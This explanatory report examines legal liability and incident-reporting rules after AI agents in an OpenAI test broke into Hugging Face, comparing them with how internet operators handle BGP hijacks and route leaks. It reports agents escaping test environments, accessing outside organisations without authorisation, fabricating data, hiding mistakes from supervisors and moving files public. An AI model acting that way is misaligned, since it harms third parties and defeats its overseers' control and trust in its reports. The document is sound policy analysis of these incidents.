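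Two months later Hugging Face still had not sued. It may have had good reasons, since OpenAI was its customer, held most of the records and controlled access to models that Hugging Face could use to defend its systems. The companies could also have settled confidentially. It is publicly known that Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt its servers, replaced its credentials, called in outside specialists and asked for help with future defences, but this does not establish who finally paid for the clean-up.

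If Hugging Face had sued for negligence, it would have had to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused its losses. OpenAI's own report provides much of the evidence of a breach, because it shows that staff knew on 27 June that agents in the test were misusing an internal server and let the test continue. OpenAI could reply that the agents used previously unknown flaws, some of them in Hugging Face's systems. That would probably reduce OpenAI's share of the blame but not remove it, because a company that tests attack skills with the safeguards off can foresee an attack even if it can't foresee which flaws the agents will use.

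OpenAI could not have defended itself in California by arguing that the agents acted on their own. Since 1 January 2026 the state's Civil Code has barred that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly caused the harm. The law removes one of the excuses that advocates of legal personhood for AI were worried about, but a claimant must still prove the rest of its case.

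### Product liability would not have covered Hugging Face

Under product liability, a claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly extends this rule to software, including AI systems, and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

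The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant records. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the damage, or both, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. The maker can try to rebut the presumption. These rules could matter a great deal for agents, because usually only the developer has the records.

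But only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, so a company such as Hugging Face cannot. The directive covers death, injury, and harm to property or data, but excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Someone whose purchased agent deletes their family photographs may therefore have a claim, while the server supplier that loses money on a mistaken order does not.

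Hugging Face's case would have failed on other grounds too. The intrusion came before the directive applied, and OpenAI had never put its research model on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but it ran without its commercial safeguards in the test, and OpenAI could have argued that this version was not the product it sold. A business in Hugging Face's position would therefore have to base its claim on negligence, a contract or some other national law, or rely on a regulator to take up the matter.

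### Others take the matter to court

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit whose systems the agents had not entered, filed the first suit against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It alleged that the agents' intrusion broke California's computer-crime law and that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not suing. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

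LASST had to show an injury of its own to bring the claim. It cited the dozens of hours its staff had spent briefing regulators and the public about the incident instead of doing other work. This looks like the weakest part of the case, because any advocacy group could create such an injury by choosing to respond to an event. LASST asked for a court order forbidding OpenAI to access computers without authorisation, directly or through agents, and did not seek damages.

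By early August, 15 state attorneys general had already instructed OpenAI to keep everything relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama sent a subpoena later that month. California sued on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance (broadly, an activity that harms or endangers the community). The California Attorney General argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

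California is suing to make OpenAI change its practices and pay civil penalties. The penalties would go to public funds, so they would not reimburse Hugging Face. OpenAI says the state has singled it out for a problem that other major AI companies share (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*).

### Anthropic's incidents and the European investigations

OpenAI has a point that other companies have had similar problems. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems in pre-release tests. METR has collected 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging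 Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, sent requests for information to both OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had reached any organisations based in the EU.

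Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg article of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research activities, and both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's position makes practical sense, because an agent that breaks into another company does the same damage whether its operator calls the work research or business. But a court would have to apply the exemption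 as written. The AI Office also received its enforcement powers only on 2 August, 20 days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended.

### The case for a mediator

*AI-on-AI Incidents*, an article from JAMS, a firm that sells mediation and arbitration, uses the Hugging Face case to argue that companies need mediation when their systems come into conflict. A mediator helps the two sides reach an agreement but cannot impose one.

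Its argument begins with the weaknesses of lawsuits. A court must trace the harm to a cause, but the cause may lie in a series of technical decisions that only a few engineers on each side understand, and each company has an incentive to describe its own decisions favourably. Courts also usually award money for past harm, which does not by itself change how a company will test its next model.

In mediation, neutral experts could instead meet with both companies' engineers and work out an agreed account of what happened without making trade secrets public. The companies could then sign enforceable commitments on testing, notifying each other when one company's systems reach the other's, and giving defenders access to capable models during an attack. JAMS expects mediation to be faster than litigation and to leave the companies more willing to cooperate.

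OpenAI and Hugging Face did some of this without a mediator. They compared evidence within a day of finding the connection, investigated together, and arranged access to OpenAI's models. A mediator would have been more useful for the two issues they had not publicly settled, the $100 million and the release of the traces. Hugging Face wanted both and OpenAI had reasons to resist, so the companies had something to bargain over.

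JAMS concedes the usual objection to mediation, that well-resourced companies can settle quietly without the rest of the industry learning anything. It accepts that mediation cannot replace forensic investigations, compulsory reports to regulators or the rights of people who did not take part. When the public needs an authoritative finding, JAMS leaves that to a court, a regulator or an independent investigation.

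The objection is serious in this case. Other companies learned from the published reports that OpenAI's staff had seen warnings in May and June, and California's investigation revealed the figure of more than 80 losses of control. A private settlement in July could have kept both from the public. Publishing a joint technical report as part of a settlement would meet much of the objection, but either company could refuse, and the owners of the other accounts that the agents used would have no say in the decision.

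## How internet networks handle routing errors without a central authority

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately owned networks, and a mistake at one of them can cut off another's customers on the other side of the world. No central office corrects these mistakes. According to APNIC's *Analysis of a route leak* (2025), nobody needs permission to join the routing system or has to show that they can run a network competently. (APNIC allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.) Network operators are in much the same position as two companies whose agents conflict, since each can correct only its own equipment, but the operators have had decades to work out how to deal with this.

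### How a network chooses a route

Each network has a number and connects directly to some other networks, its neighbours. It uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell them which internet addresses it can reach. A neighbour that accepts an announcement adds its own number and passes the announcement on. A distant network therefore receives a path, which lists the networks that traffic would cross to reach those addresses. BGP has no built-in way to check that an announcement is true.

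Each announcement covers a block of addresses. The block 208.65.152.0/22 contains every address with the same first 22 of 32 binary digits. The other 10 digits can vary, so the block has 1,024 addresses. A /24 contains 256 addresses and a /25 contains 128. If a router has routes to both a large block and a smaller block inside it, it uses the smaller block's route for the addresses that both cover. Path length matters only when two routes cover exactly the same block. A network that announces a small piece of somebody else's block will therefore attract the traffic for that piece from every network that accepts the announcement.

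A hijack happens when a network announces addresses it does not control, and a route leak happens when a network passes a route to a neighbour that should not have received it. Herdes, Xygkou and Zhang explain in *BGP Role model* that who should receive a route depends on who pays whom. Customers pay a provider for access to the rest of the internet, while peers usually exchange traffic for free. A network should announce routes learned from a provider or peer only to its customers. If a small company announces one provider's routes to another, it is offering to carry traffic between them without pay, over lines that may be far too small.

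"Hijack" suggests malice and "leak" suggests an accident, but LACNIC's *A Brief History of the Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents* notes that some incidents involve both, and that experts disagree about the labels.

### Pakistan Telecom and YouTube, 24 February 2008

In February 2008 the government of Pakistan ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom assigned YouTube's addresses to its own machines, so that its users would reach those machines instead of YouTube, according to *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008). Filtering out traffic to the addresses would have been the obvious method. The company also announced the addresses to PCCW Global, one of the providers that connected it to the rest of the world.

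RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* reconstructs what happened next. RIPE NCC is the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, and it collects routing data from networks around the world.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 18:47 | YouTube announces 208.65.152.0/22, as usual |
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces 208.65.153.0/24, a quarter of that block, and PCCW passes it on |
| 18:49 | The false route reaches its widest extent in RIPE NCC's data |
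| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same /24 |
| 20:18 | YouTube also announces the two /25s that make up the /24 |
| 20:51 | The false route now lists Pakistan Telecom's number an extra time, so its path is longer and more routers prefer YouTube's |
| 21:01 | PCCW withdraws every route that originated at Pakistan Telecom, which ends the hijack |

The false /24 route covered all three addresses of YouTube's website. Routers that received it chose it over YouTube's /22 because it was more specific. It spread within two minutes, and YouTube took 80 minutes to respond. YouTube then announced its own /24, but this recovered only part of the traffic. The two routes were now equally specific, so routers chose the shorter path, and for some that path led to Pakistan.

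Every network should have preferred the two /25s, but many ignore blocks smaller than a /24. In RIPE NCC's data, 112 networks carried YouTube's /22 and only 21 carried the /25 that contained its website. Ulevitch (2008), in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack*, observed that none of YouTube's own providers seemed to have accepted even its /24, and warned that strict filters on customers can backfire. Such filters would have stopped Pakistan Telecom's announcement, but they can also block the announcements a victim makes to recover its traffic.

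YouTube could only compete with the false route, whereas PCCW could remove it. When PCCW did so, it kept the routes of other Pakistani networks that reached the world through Pakistan Telecom. PCCW could have prevented the incident by checking which addresses its customer was entitled to announce, as an analysis on the website CircleID recommended at the time.

Competing with a false route can also start a conflict loop. In June 2026 the Indian carrier Rcom tried to block the messaging service Telegram by the same method, and its false routes leaked abroad. Telegram announced smaller address blocks to win its traffic back, and hours later Rcom hijacked those too, as Madory (2026) reports in *When Local Blocks Go Global*. Unlike the booksellers' price loop, this one cannot run for long, because most networks reject address blocks below a certain size.

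### Trying to reach Verizon in 2019

The leak of 24 June 2019 began at DQE Communications, an internet provider in Pennsylvania. DQE used software that splits address blocks into smaller ones to steer traffic within its own network. It sent the split routes to a customer, Allegheny Technologies, which passed them to its other provider, Verizon, which announced them to the rest of the internet. Because the split routes were more specific than the real ones, routers preferred them and sent traffic for Amazon, Cloudflare and many others through networks that could not carry it.

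Cloudflare, which delivers websites on behalf of other companies, lost about 15% of its global traffic at the worst point. It could see which networks were involved, but it was 6:30 a.m. in Pennsylvania. Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet* describes how an engineer reached DQE, which after a short delay found somebody who could fix the problem. DQE stopped sending the split routes while on the phone with Cloudflare. More than eight hours after the incident, Verizon still had not answered Cloudflare's emails or calls. The leak lasted just over two hours, according to *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts* (Levy, 2019).

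Levy found that three other large networks, AT&T, NTT and Telia, had kept the leaked routes out without waiting for Verizon. They refused any route that came from one of the largest networks and passed through another further down the path. The largest networks all connect directly to one another, so such a route must be a leak. A company that deals with other companies' agents could similarly refuse requests that no legitimate agent would make, without first finding out who sent them.

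### Contacts, mailing lists and disconnection

Registries such as APNIC and RIPE NCC record contact details for each network, and many networks also list theirs in PeeringDB, a shared database of networks and the places where they connect. These records can be wrong. Stephen, who worked for a Toronto internet exchange, recalled in *AS3266* (2018) that he told PeeringDB a company called Bitcanal was falsely claiming to connect there, but never heard back. Even a correct contact may not reply, as Cloudflare found with Verizon.

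When private contact fails, operators can complain on a mailing list that their peers read. On 25 June 2018, the security researcher Ronald Guilmette wrote to the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) list about Bitcanal, a Portuguese company he called a "Hijack Factory", and asked why its providers still carried its hijacked routes. According to APNIC's *Shutting down the BGP Hijack Factory* (2018), Bitcanal had been hijacking with impunity for many years.

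The providers GTT and Cogent then disconnected Bitcanal. It moved to the Belgian provider BICS, which dropped it within days, and then to Germany's Meerfarbig, which also dropped it. The Register's *BGP hijacker booted off the Internet's backbone* (2018) reported on 11 July that Bitcanal had practically no way to reach the internet after Hurricane Electric and IPTelecom also disconnected it. Paseka (2018) wrote in *AS3266* that some internet exchanges, where many networks connect in one place, also seemed to have cut it off.

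Networks also refuse connections for commercial reasons, but in this case disconnection was a punishment, and it worked in 16 days because the whole industry was watching. Before Guilmette's message, each provider had little reason to act alone, because a provider that disconnects a hijacker loses a paying customer, who can sign up with a competitor the next day.

Nobody rules on whether an accused network is guilty. In 2019 some members of RIPE, the community of network operators that sets RIPE NCC's policies, proposed declaring hijacking a policy violation. They withdrew it because they could not answer concerns that it would expose RIPE NCC to unacceptable liability (Schmidt, 2019, *2019-03 Policy Proposal Withdrawn (Resource Hijacking is a RIPE Policy Violation)*). An industry body that judged disputes between AI companies would face the same risk of a lawsuit from the losing company,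 unless the companies agreed in advance not to sue.

Networks accused of routing errors or hijacks defend themselves in public. In May 2026, someone on the NANOG mailing list accused a network of hijacking several Chinese carriers. Tian (2026) replied that a faulty filter had sent the routes only to a collector that gathers routing data for a public website, not to routers that carry traffic. Other operators can check such a claim against public data, but the data can't settle every question. When a Venezuelan provider leaked routes around the time of the US capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Cloudflare's *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela* found ten other leaks by the same provider since early December. It concluded that poor technical practice could explain the leaks, but could not establish what had happened that day.

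### Checks that stop an error before anyone has to call

Networks that join MANRS (Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security) promise to filter false announcements, keep their contact details current and publish which routes they intend to announce. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reports that in May 2024 signed records covered 71% of MANRS participants' routes, compared with just over half of all routes for IPv4, the older and more common kind of internet address. The difference may partly reflect who joins, since careless operators have little reason to sign up. The promises are voluntary and don't bind networks that haven't joined.

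The signed records are part of a system called Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of an address block signs a statement specifying which network may originate routes to it and how small the announced pieces may be. Other networks can then reject any route that contradicts the statement. If YouTube had been able to sign such a statement for its /22 in 2008, Pakistan Telecom's /24 would have contradicted it in both origin and size.

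In February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes matched a signed record, 2.0% contradicted one and 37.7% had none, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026) uses a different count and reports that coverage had reached 67.43% of all routes by 29 June. Signing helps only if other networks check routes against the records, but many large ones now do. The monitoring company Kentik found that routes contradicting a record rarely spread to more than a third of the internet. Telegram had signed all its routes before Rcom tried to block it, and only 1.6% of Madory's monitoring points picked up the false route he traced. The incident would have stayed inside India if Rcom's own provider and two other Indian networks had also checked.

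RPKI checks only the network at the origin of a path, so it misses most leaks, in which the origin is genuine but the route has gone to the wrong neighbour. RFC 9234, a technical standard from 2022, addresses these leaks. Routers in neighbouring networks exchange their networks' roles, such as customer and provider, and don't connect if the roles are incompatible. When a network sends a route to a customer or peer, its router attaches a mark meaning "only to customers". If a provider receives a marked route from one of its customers, the route has leaked, and the provider's router rejects it.

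Few networks use the standard yet. Over three months in 2026, Herdes and colleagues saw only 67 networks set the mark, although Cloudflare, where they work, connects to thousands. Huawei and Nokia routers did not support it in August, and Cisco was about to add support to one of its main systems. Two of the largest networks, GTT and Arelion, were also deleting the mark from routes they passed on, a precaution they had adopted after past incidents with faulty routing messages. After Herdes and colleagues contacted both, Arelion soon stopped, but GTT had not changed its settings by publication.

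The mark would not have helped YouTube, because Pakistan Telecom announced YouTube's addresses as its own, and a customer is supposed to announce its own addresses to its provider.

### A hijack that passed the origin check

In February 2026 an operator responding to *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review* (Snijders, 2026) remarked that RPKI stops some configuration mistakes but does nothing to stop attackers. A hijack that August supported the claim about attackers. The victim was Softaculous, which makes Virtualizor, a program hosting companies use to manage customers' virtual machines. Its update servers used addresses belonging to the German company Hetzner.

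On 28 August at 20:57 UTC, the Romanian network NexonHost began announcing a /24 that contained those servers, and its provider, Zet.net, passed the route on. The route counted as valid because its path falsely listed Hetzner as the origin and Hetzner's signed record allowed blocks as small as a /24 (Madory, 2026, *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*). Within 33 minutes, the attacker also had a genuine security certificate for Softaculous's web addresses, because the certificate issuer's checks had gone to the attacker's server as well.

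Softaculous could not announce a competing route the way YouTube had, because only Hetzner could legitimately announce the addresses. It reported the hijack to Hetzner and, by its own account, had to escalate repeatedly. Nearly 12 hours after the hijack began, Hetzner announced the /24 itself, and within minutes no monitored network was following the false route. Hetzner withdrew its announcement that afternoon. The false route returned at 19:55 and lasted until Hetzner intervened again the next morning, about 33 hours after the hijack began, according to the timeline in Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026).

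Restoring the route did not repair the servers that had already installed a malicious update. Softaculous cannot list them all because the attacker's machine, not its own, sent the files. One hosting company found changes on 5 of its 34 servers, according to Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* (2026). It isn't known whether NexonHost, one of its customers or an intruder sent the route announcement. Neither Romanian company had commented when Ipregistry published its account in September.

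Zet.net could have stopped the hijack at the start with an ordinary filter on its customer's announcements. Hetzner has since tightened its signed record, so the same route would now fail. A newer signed record, called ASPA, lists a network's legitimate providers and would have exposed NexonHost as an impostor. By September 2026, 2.89% of networks had published one, up from about 0.5% at the start of the year, but few networks check them.

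### Applying the operators' methods to agents

An AI company could easily keep similar contact records. It would need someone on duty at all hours with the authority to halt an agent, since DQE's leak ended only when Cloudflare reached a person who could change the routes. But a victim of a routing error can also use the BGP path to find out whom to call. The attacker in August forged Hetzner's number, yet NexonHost and Zet.net still appeared in the path. An agent's request usually carries no such list, which is partly why Hugging Face took a week to learn whose agents had broken in. If cloud hosts and other intermediaries each recorded who had passed them a request, an investigator could at least trace it back to the first one that kept honest records.

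Disconnection would also work against some agents. A cloud host, a marketplace or the company that supplies the underlying model could stop an agent whose operator does not respond, much as PCCW removed Pakistan Telecom's routes. That company would need to be able to stop only the harmful agent, because suspending the operator's whole account could also halt agents doing legitimate work for other clients. It would also need to warn other hosts, because an agent with stolen credentials can move to another service in seconds, whereas Bitcanal took days to find each new provider.

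The practice of publishing post-mortems also applies to AI agents. On 22 January 2026 an automated configuration change at Cloudflare leaked other networks' routes through Miami. Staff began investigating after 15 minutes and reversed the change by hand 10 minutes later. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026), published the next day, included a timeline, the faulty settings and an apology to the outside networks affected. Operators welcomed the candour, including Matt (2026), who hoped in *When it even happens to the best of us* that others could learn from the mistake without repeating it.

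Outsiders could check much of Cloudflare's account because RIPE NCC and others archive routing announcements from around the world. Agents' errors are much harder to check, because an agent can copy a file or agree to a bad price in an exchange that only two companies ever see, while a bad route has to be visible to do widespread harm. Unless a company lets independent investigators in, readers of its post-mortem have to rely on the company's own logs.

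Agents' actions can also be much harder to reverse than routing errors. Once somebody withdraws a false route, traffic normally returns to the right place within minutes, so operators can stop the error first and argue about blame later. Stopping an agent does not retrieve the data it has copied or the money it has paid. In the closest routing equivalent, the malicious Virtualizor update, victims still had to inspect their servers after the route was back to normal.

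The routing system has no body that awards compensation. A network that loses traffic can seek compensation under its contracts or in court, but otherwise it bears the loss itself. Operators may tolerate this because most outages are short and any network can be at fault next time, as Cloudflare was in 2026 after being a victim in 2019. A small supplier that loses money to a large company's purchasing agent can't expect the roles to reverse.

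## Plans for reporting agent incidents between companies

Unlike a false internet route, an agent's break-in leaves no public trail, so the harmed company may depend on the agent's operator to report it. By late 2026, both voluntary schemes and laws covered AI incident reporting, but under most of them the report goes to someone other than the victim.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Of these plans, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) deals most directly with one company's agent harming another company. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition Nvidia had launched a week earlier, published a draft on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Linux Foundation,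 a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, released the draft for public comment.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a draft plan under which members would have to report when an AI system enters or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also have to report some near misses. According to the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so an operator that mistook the target for a simulation would still have to report the attack.

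The deadlines below combine the accounts in Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the organisations that the incident affected |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE an initial report, in confidence |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
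| 90 days | Gives an update on what it has fixed |

The public report is the easiest of these to avoid, because it is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A company that expects a lawsuit could cite the legal constraint and publish nothing for a long time.

Members would also preserve evidence, including the agent's prompts, traces and calls to outside tools, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the software around the model could serve as the agent's flight recorder, because it has a view of everything the agent does. That software often belongs to the operator, while the developer may hold the model's full reasoning. If the operator joined SAFE and the developer did not, the recording could lack the reasoning behind the agent's actions.

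SAFE would compare the confidential reports, look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls against them. It might also publish tests and detection rules that any company could use. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says governance would be independent, so that no single vendor controls the findings. Government agencies could take part only as observers.

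More than 120 organisations belonged to the alliance by early August, including Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, according to The Stack. It reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined because he was worried about people turning open-weight models, which the alliance promotes, into weapons. His objection was therefore to promoting these models, not to sharing information about incidents. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reports that all three companies back Akrites, another Linux Foundation project, which coordinates the repair of security flaws in open-source software.

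The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic still matters a great deal because SAFE would bind only its members. Neither company would have had to report the break-ins that its agents committed in 2026. The scheme could cover their models indirectly, though, since members such as Visa and Capital One might run agents built on them.

Nvidia handed the Open Secure AI Alliance over to the Linux Foundation on 2 September 2026. That month the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so the proposed deadlines were not yet binding.

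### The Frontier Model Forum shares risks among its members

The largest developers already had a channel of their own. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

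- flaws in models, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards)
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at acting without human control

An agent's break-in at a supplier would not automatically fall under any of these. The developer might tell the other members that its model was unexpectedly good at hacking, but the agreement restricts sharing to member firms, so neither the supplier nor Hugging Face would hear anything.

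In May 2026 the forum published a brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which argues that companies and governments confuse three activities. Information sharing is continuous, usually voluntary and runs in several directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it.

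The brief warns against rules that blur these activities. If telling a rival about a near miss could trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, companies would share less. If the definition of an incident is too broad, serious cases get lost among trivial ones. And if a deadline assumes the company already knows the root cause, the report will be unreliable.

SAFE combines all three activities, so it is open to some of these criticisms. Its timetable mostly avoids the problem with deadlines, because the first report can be short and the member has 90 days to describe its repairs. Near misses are harder to handle, because agents may be denied access to something and give up thousands of times a day. Without a precise threshold, one member might report every attempt and another none.

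The forum's scheme does not clearly provide for telling the victim. Information sharing is for developers, researchers and governments, and incident reports go to an authority. The brief lists "affected parties" among those involved in incident response, but it mostly describes the developer's own staff, lawyers and consultants. A developer could follow the brief closely without telling the harmed company about the incident.

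### OpenAI's own framework

Some incidents don't look like security breaches. In 2026 OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with their own activity, and the company's leadership knew for weeks before saying anything publicly, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it within a day of making the connection, but it regarded the wiki incident as another example of misalignment (behaviour that diverges from what people intended), which it had already described in its research. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI conceded that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such behaviour. It was also still notifying others its models had affected in less significant ways.

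OpenAI released a framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September 2026 and described six new incidents. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes from the people in charge of them. All six incidents occurred in the previous six months, while the systems were still in development.

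This policy covers behaviour that SAFE would probably miss, because an agent that invents data has not entered anyone's system. But it binds only the company that adopted it. A public account also helps a harmed company only if that company reads it and recognises its own systems, so the owner of a small wiki needs a direct message.

### What the EU and California require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. In practice, this duty applies to developers of the most capable models. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

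A code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for the other serious harms. While the incident continues, the developer updates its report at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

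Neither the Act nor the code requires a developer to notify a company harmed by its model. The AI Office could pass on a warning, but the Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets in the information they receive. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce developers' duties under the Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to fix or withdraw it, and impose fines, none of which go to the harmed company.

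California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

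The definition leaves out most harm between companies. It covers losing control of a model, or someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up the model), but only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

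SB 53 doesn't require anyone to tell the victim either, but it requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, so a harmed company can report an incident that the developer has not. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office's yearly summaries, which begin in 2027, must be anonymous. If a large developer fails to report, the Attorney General can seek penalties in court of up to $1 million per violation.

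In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules. It includes procedures for reporting critical safety incidents outside the company. It is separate from the September framework, which deals with misalignment more generally.

### One break-in under three sets of rules

Suppose an AI developer sells a purchasing agent to businesses and runs it for them. A buyer sends the agent to negotiate for servers with a supplier in the Netherlands. On Monday 1 March, the agent finds a password in a shared document, logs in to the supplier's sales system and copies the file of minimum prices. It also leaves a note in the system containing the buyer's spending limit. The supplier doesn't notice any of this. The developer's staff find the login in a routine check on Monday 8 March and can see whose system it was.

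Suppose also that SAFE has come into force as drafted, that the developer belongs to it and has signed the EU code, and that every reporting deadline is counted from 8 March.

Under SAFE, the developer would notify the supplier on 8 March or very soon afterwards. It would notify the buyer by Thursday 11 March, because the buyer is a customer and had data exposed. It would send SAFE the initial report by Friday 12 March. The public version would be due by 7 April and the update on repairs by 6 June.

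The EU code would require the developer to report to the AI Office by 13 March if the theft of a price file counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer would judge this first, and could plausibly decide that it doesn't. SB 53 would require no report, because nobody was hurt, the damage is far below $1 billion and the agent did not deceive its developer.

| Rules | Who receives the first report | When the supplier must hear |
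|---|---|---|
| SAFE | The supplier | As soon as possible after 8 March |
| EU code | The AI Office, by 13 March | No deadline |
| SB 53 | Nobody | No deadline |

The supplier might hear sooner if, for example, its contract with the buyer required notice. But if it relied on the EU and Californian rules, it could keep negotiating for months with an agent that knew its lowest price. A late warning to the supplier would also delay notice to anyone else who needed to know. If the agent had copied personal data, European data protection law would give the supplier 72 hours to tell its regulator, but that period begins only once the supplier is aware of the breach.

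Even SAFE's first deadline depends on the developer finding the incident. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the intrusion until a week after it ended, so a duty to notify promptly would have done little for Hugging Face. The duty to report near misses might have helped more, because it could have made OpenAI's staff examine the earlier warnings properly, though nobody knew at the time that Hugging Face was a target.

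Reaching the victim can be difficult too. Companies often don't know who the victims are and may have only one email address for them, according to an analysis Schneier quotes in *A Cyberattack Victim Notification Framework*. Victims also distrust warnings by email, because criminals send fake ones about hacked accounts. A supplier that received an email beginning "our agent has your password" might well delete it. SAFE could help a little by confirming to the supplier that the warning was real.

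### Fear of being sued

A company that reports a break-in by its own agent gives evidence to people who may want to sue it. SAFE offers no legal protection, or safe harbour, to members that come forward. The AI company TinyFish quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights" and concludes that a claimant's lawyer could demand the records that members preserve for the industry's benefit.

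Aviation deals with this problem by rewarding people who report. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, and NASA removes their names before adding the reports to its database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, waives certain disciplinary actions for pilots who report within ten days, according to its *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents*. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, writes in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that he once strayed into restricted airspace because another call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction. He reported the mistake because he trusted NASA and the report gave him limited immunity.

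Accascina thinks SAFE lacks a public body to fill NASA's role. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies immunity after so many escapes, and that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft on radar whether or not its pilot reports anything. He asked what SAFE could offer without immunity or an equivalent of radar. Accascina answered that it would at least provide a common system of record.

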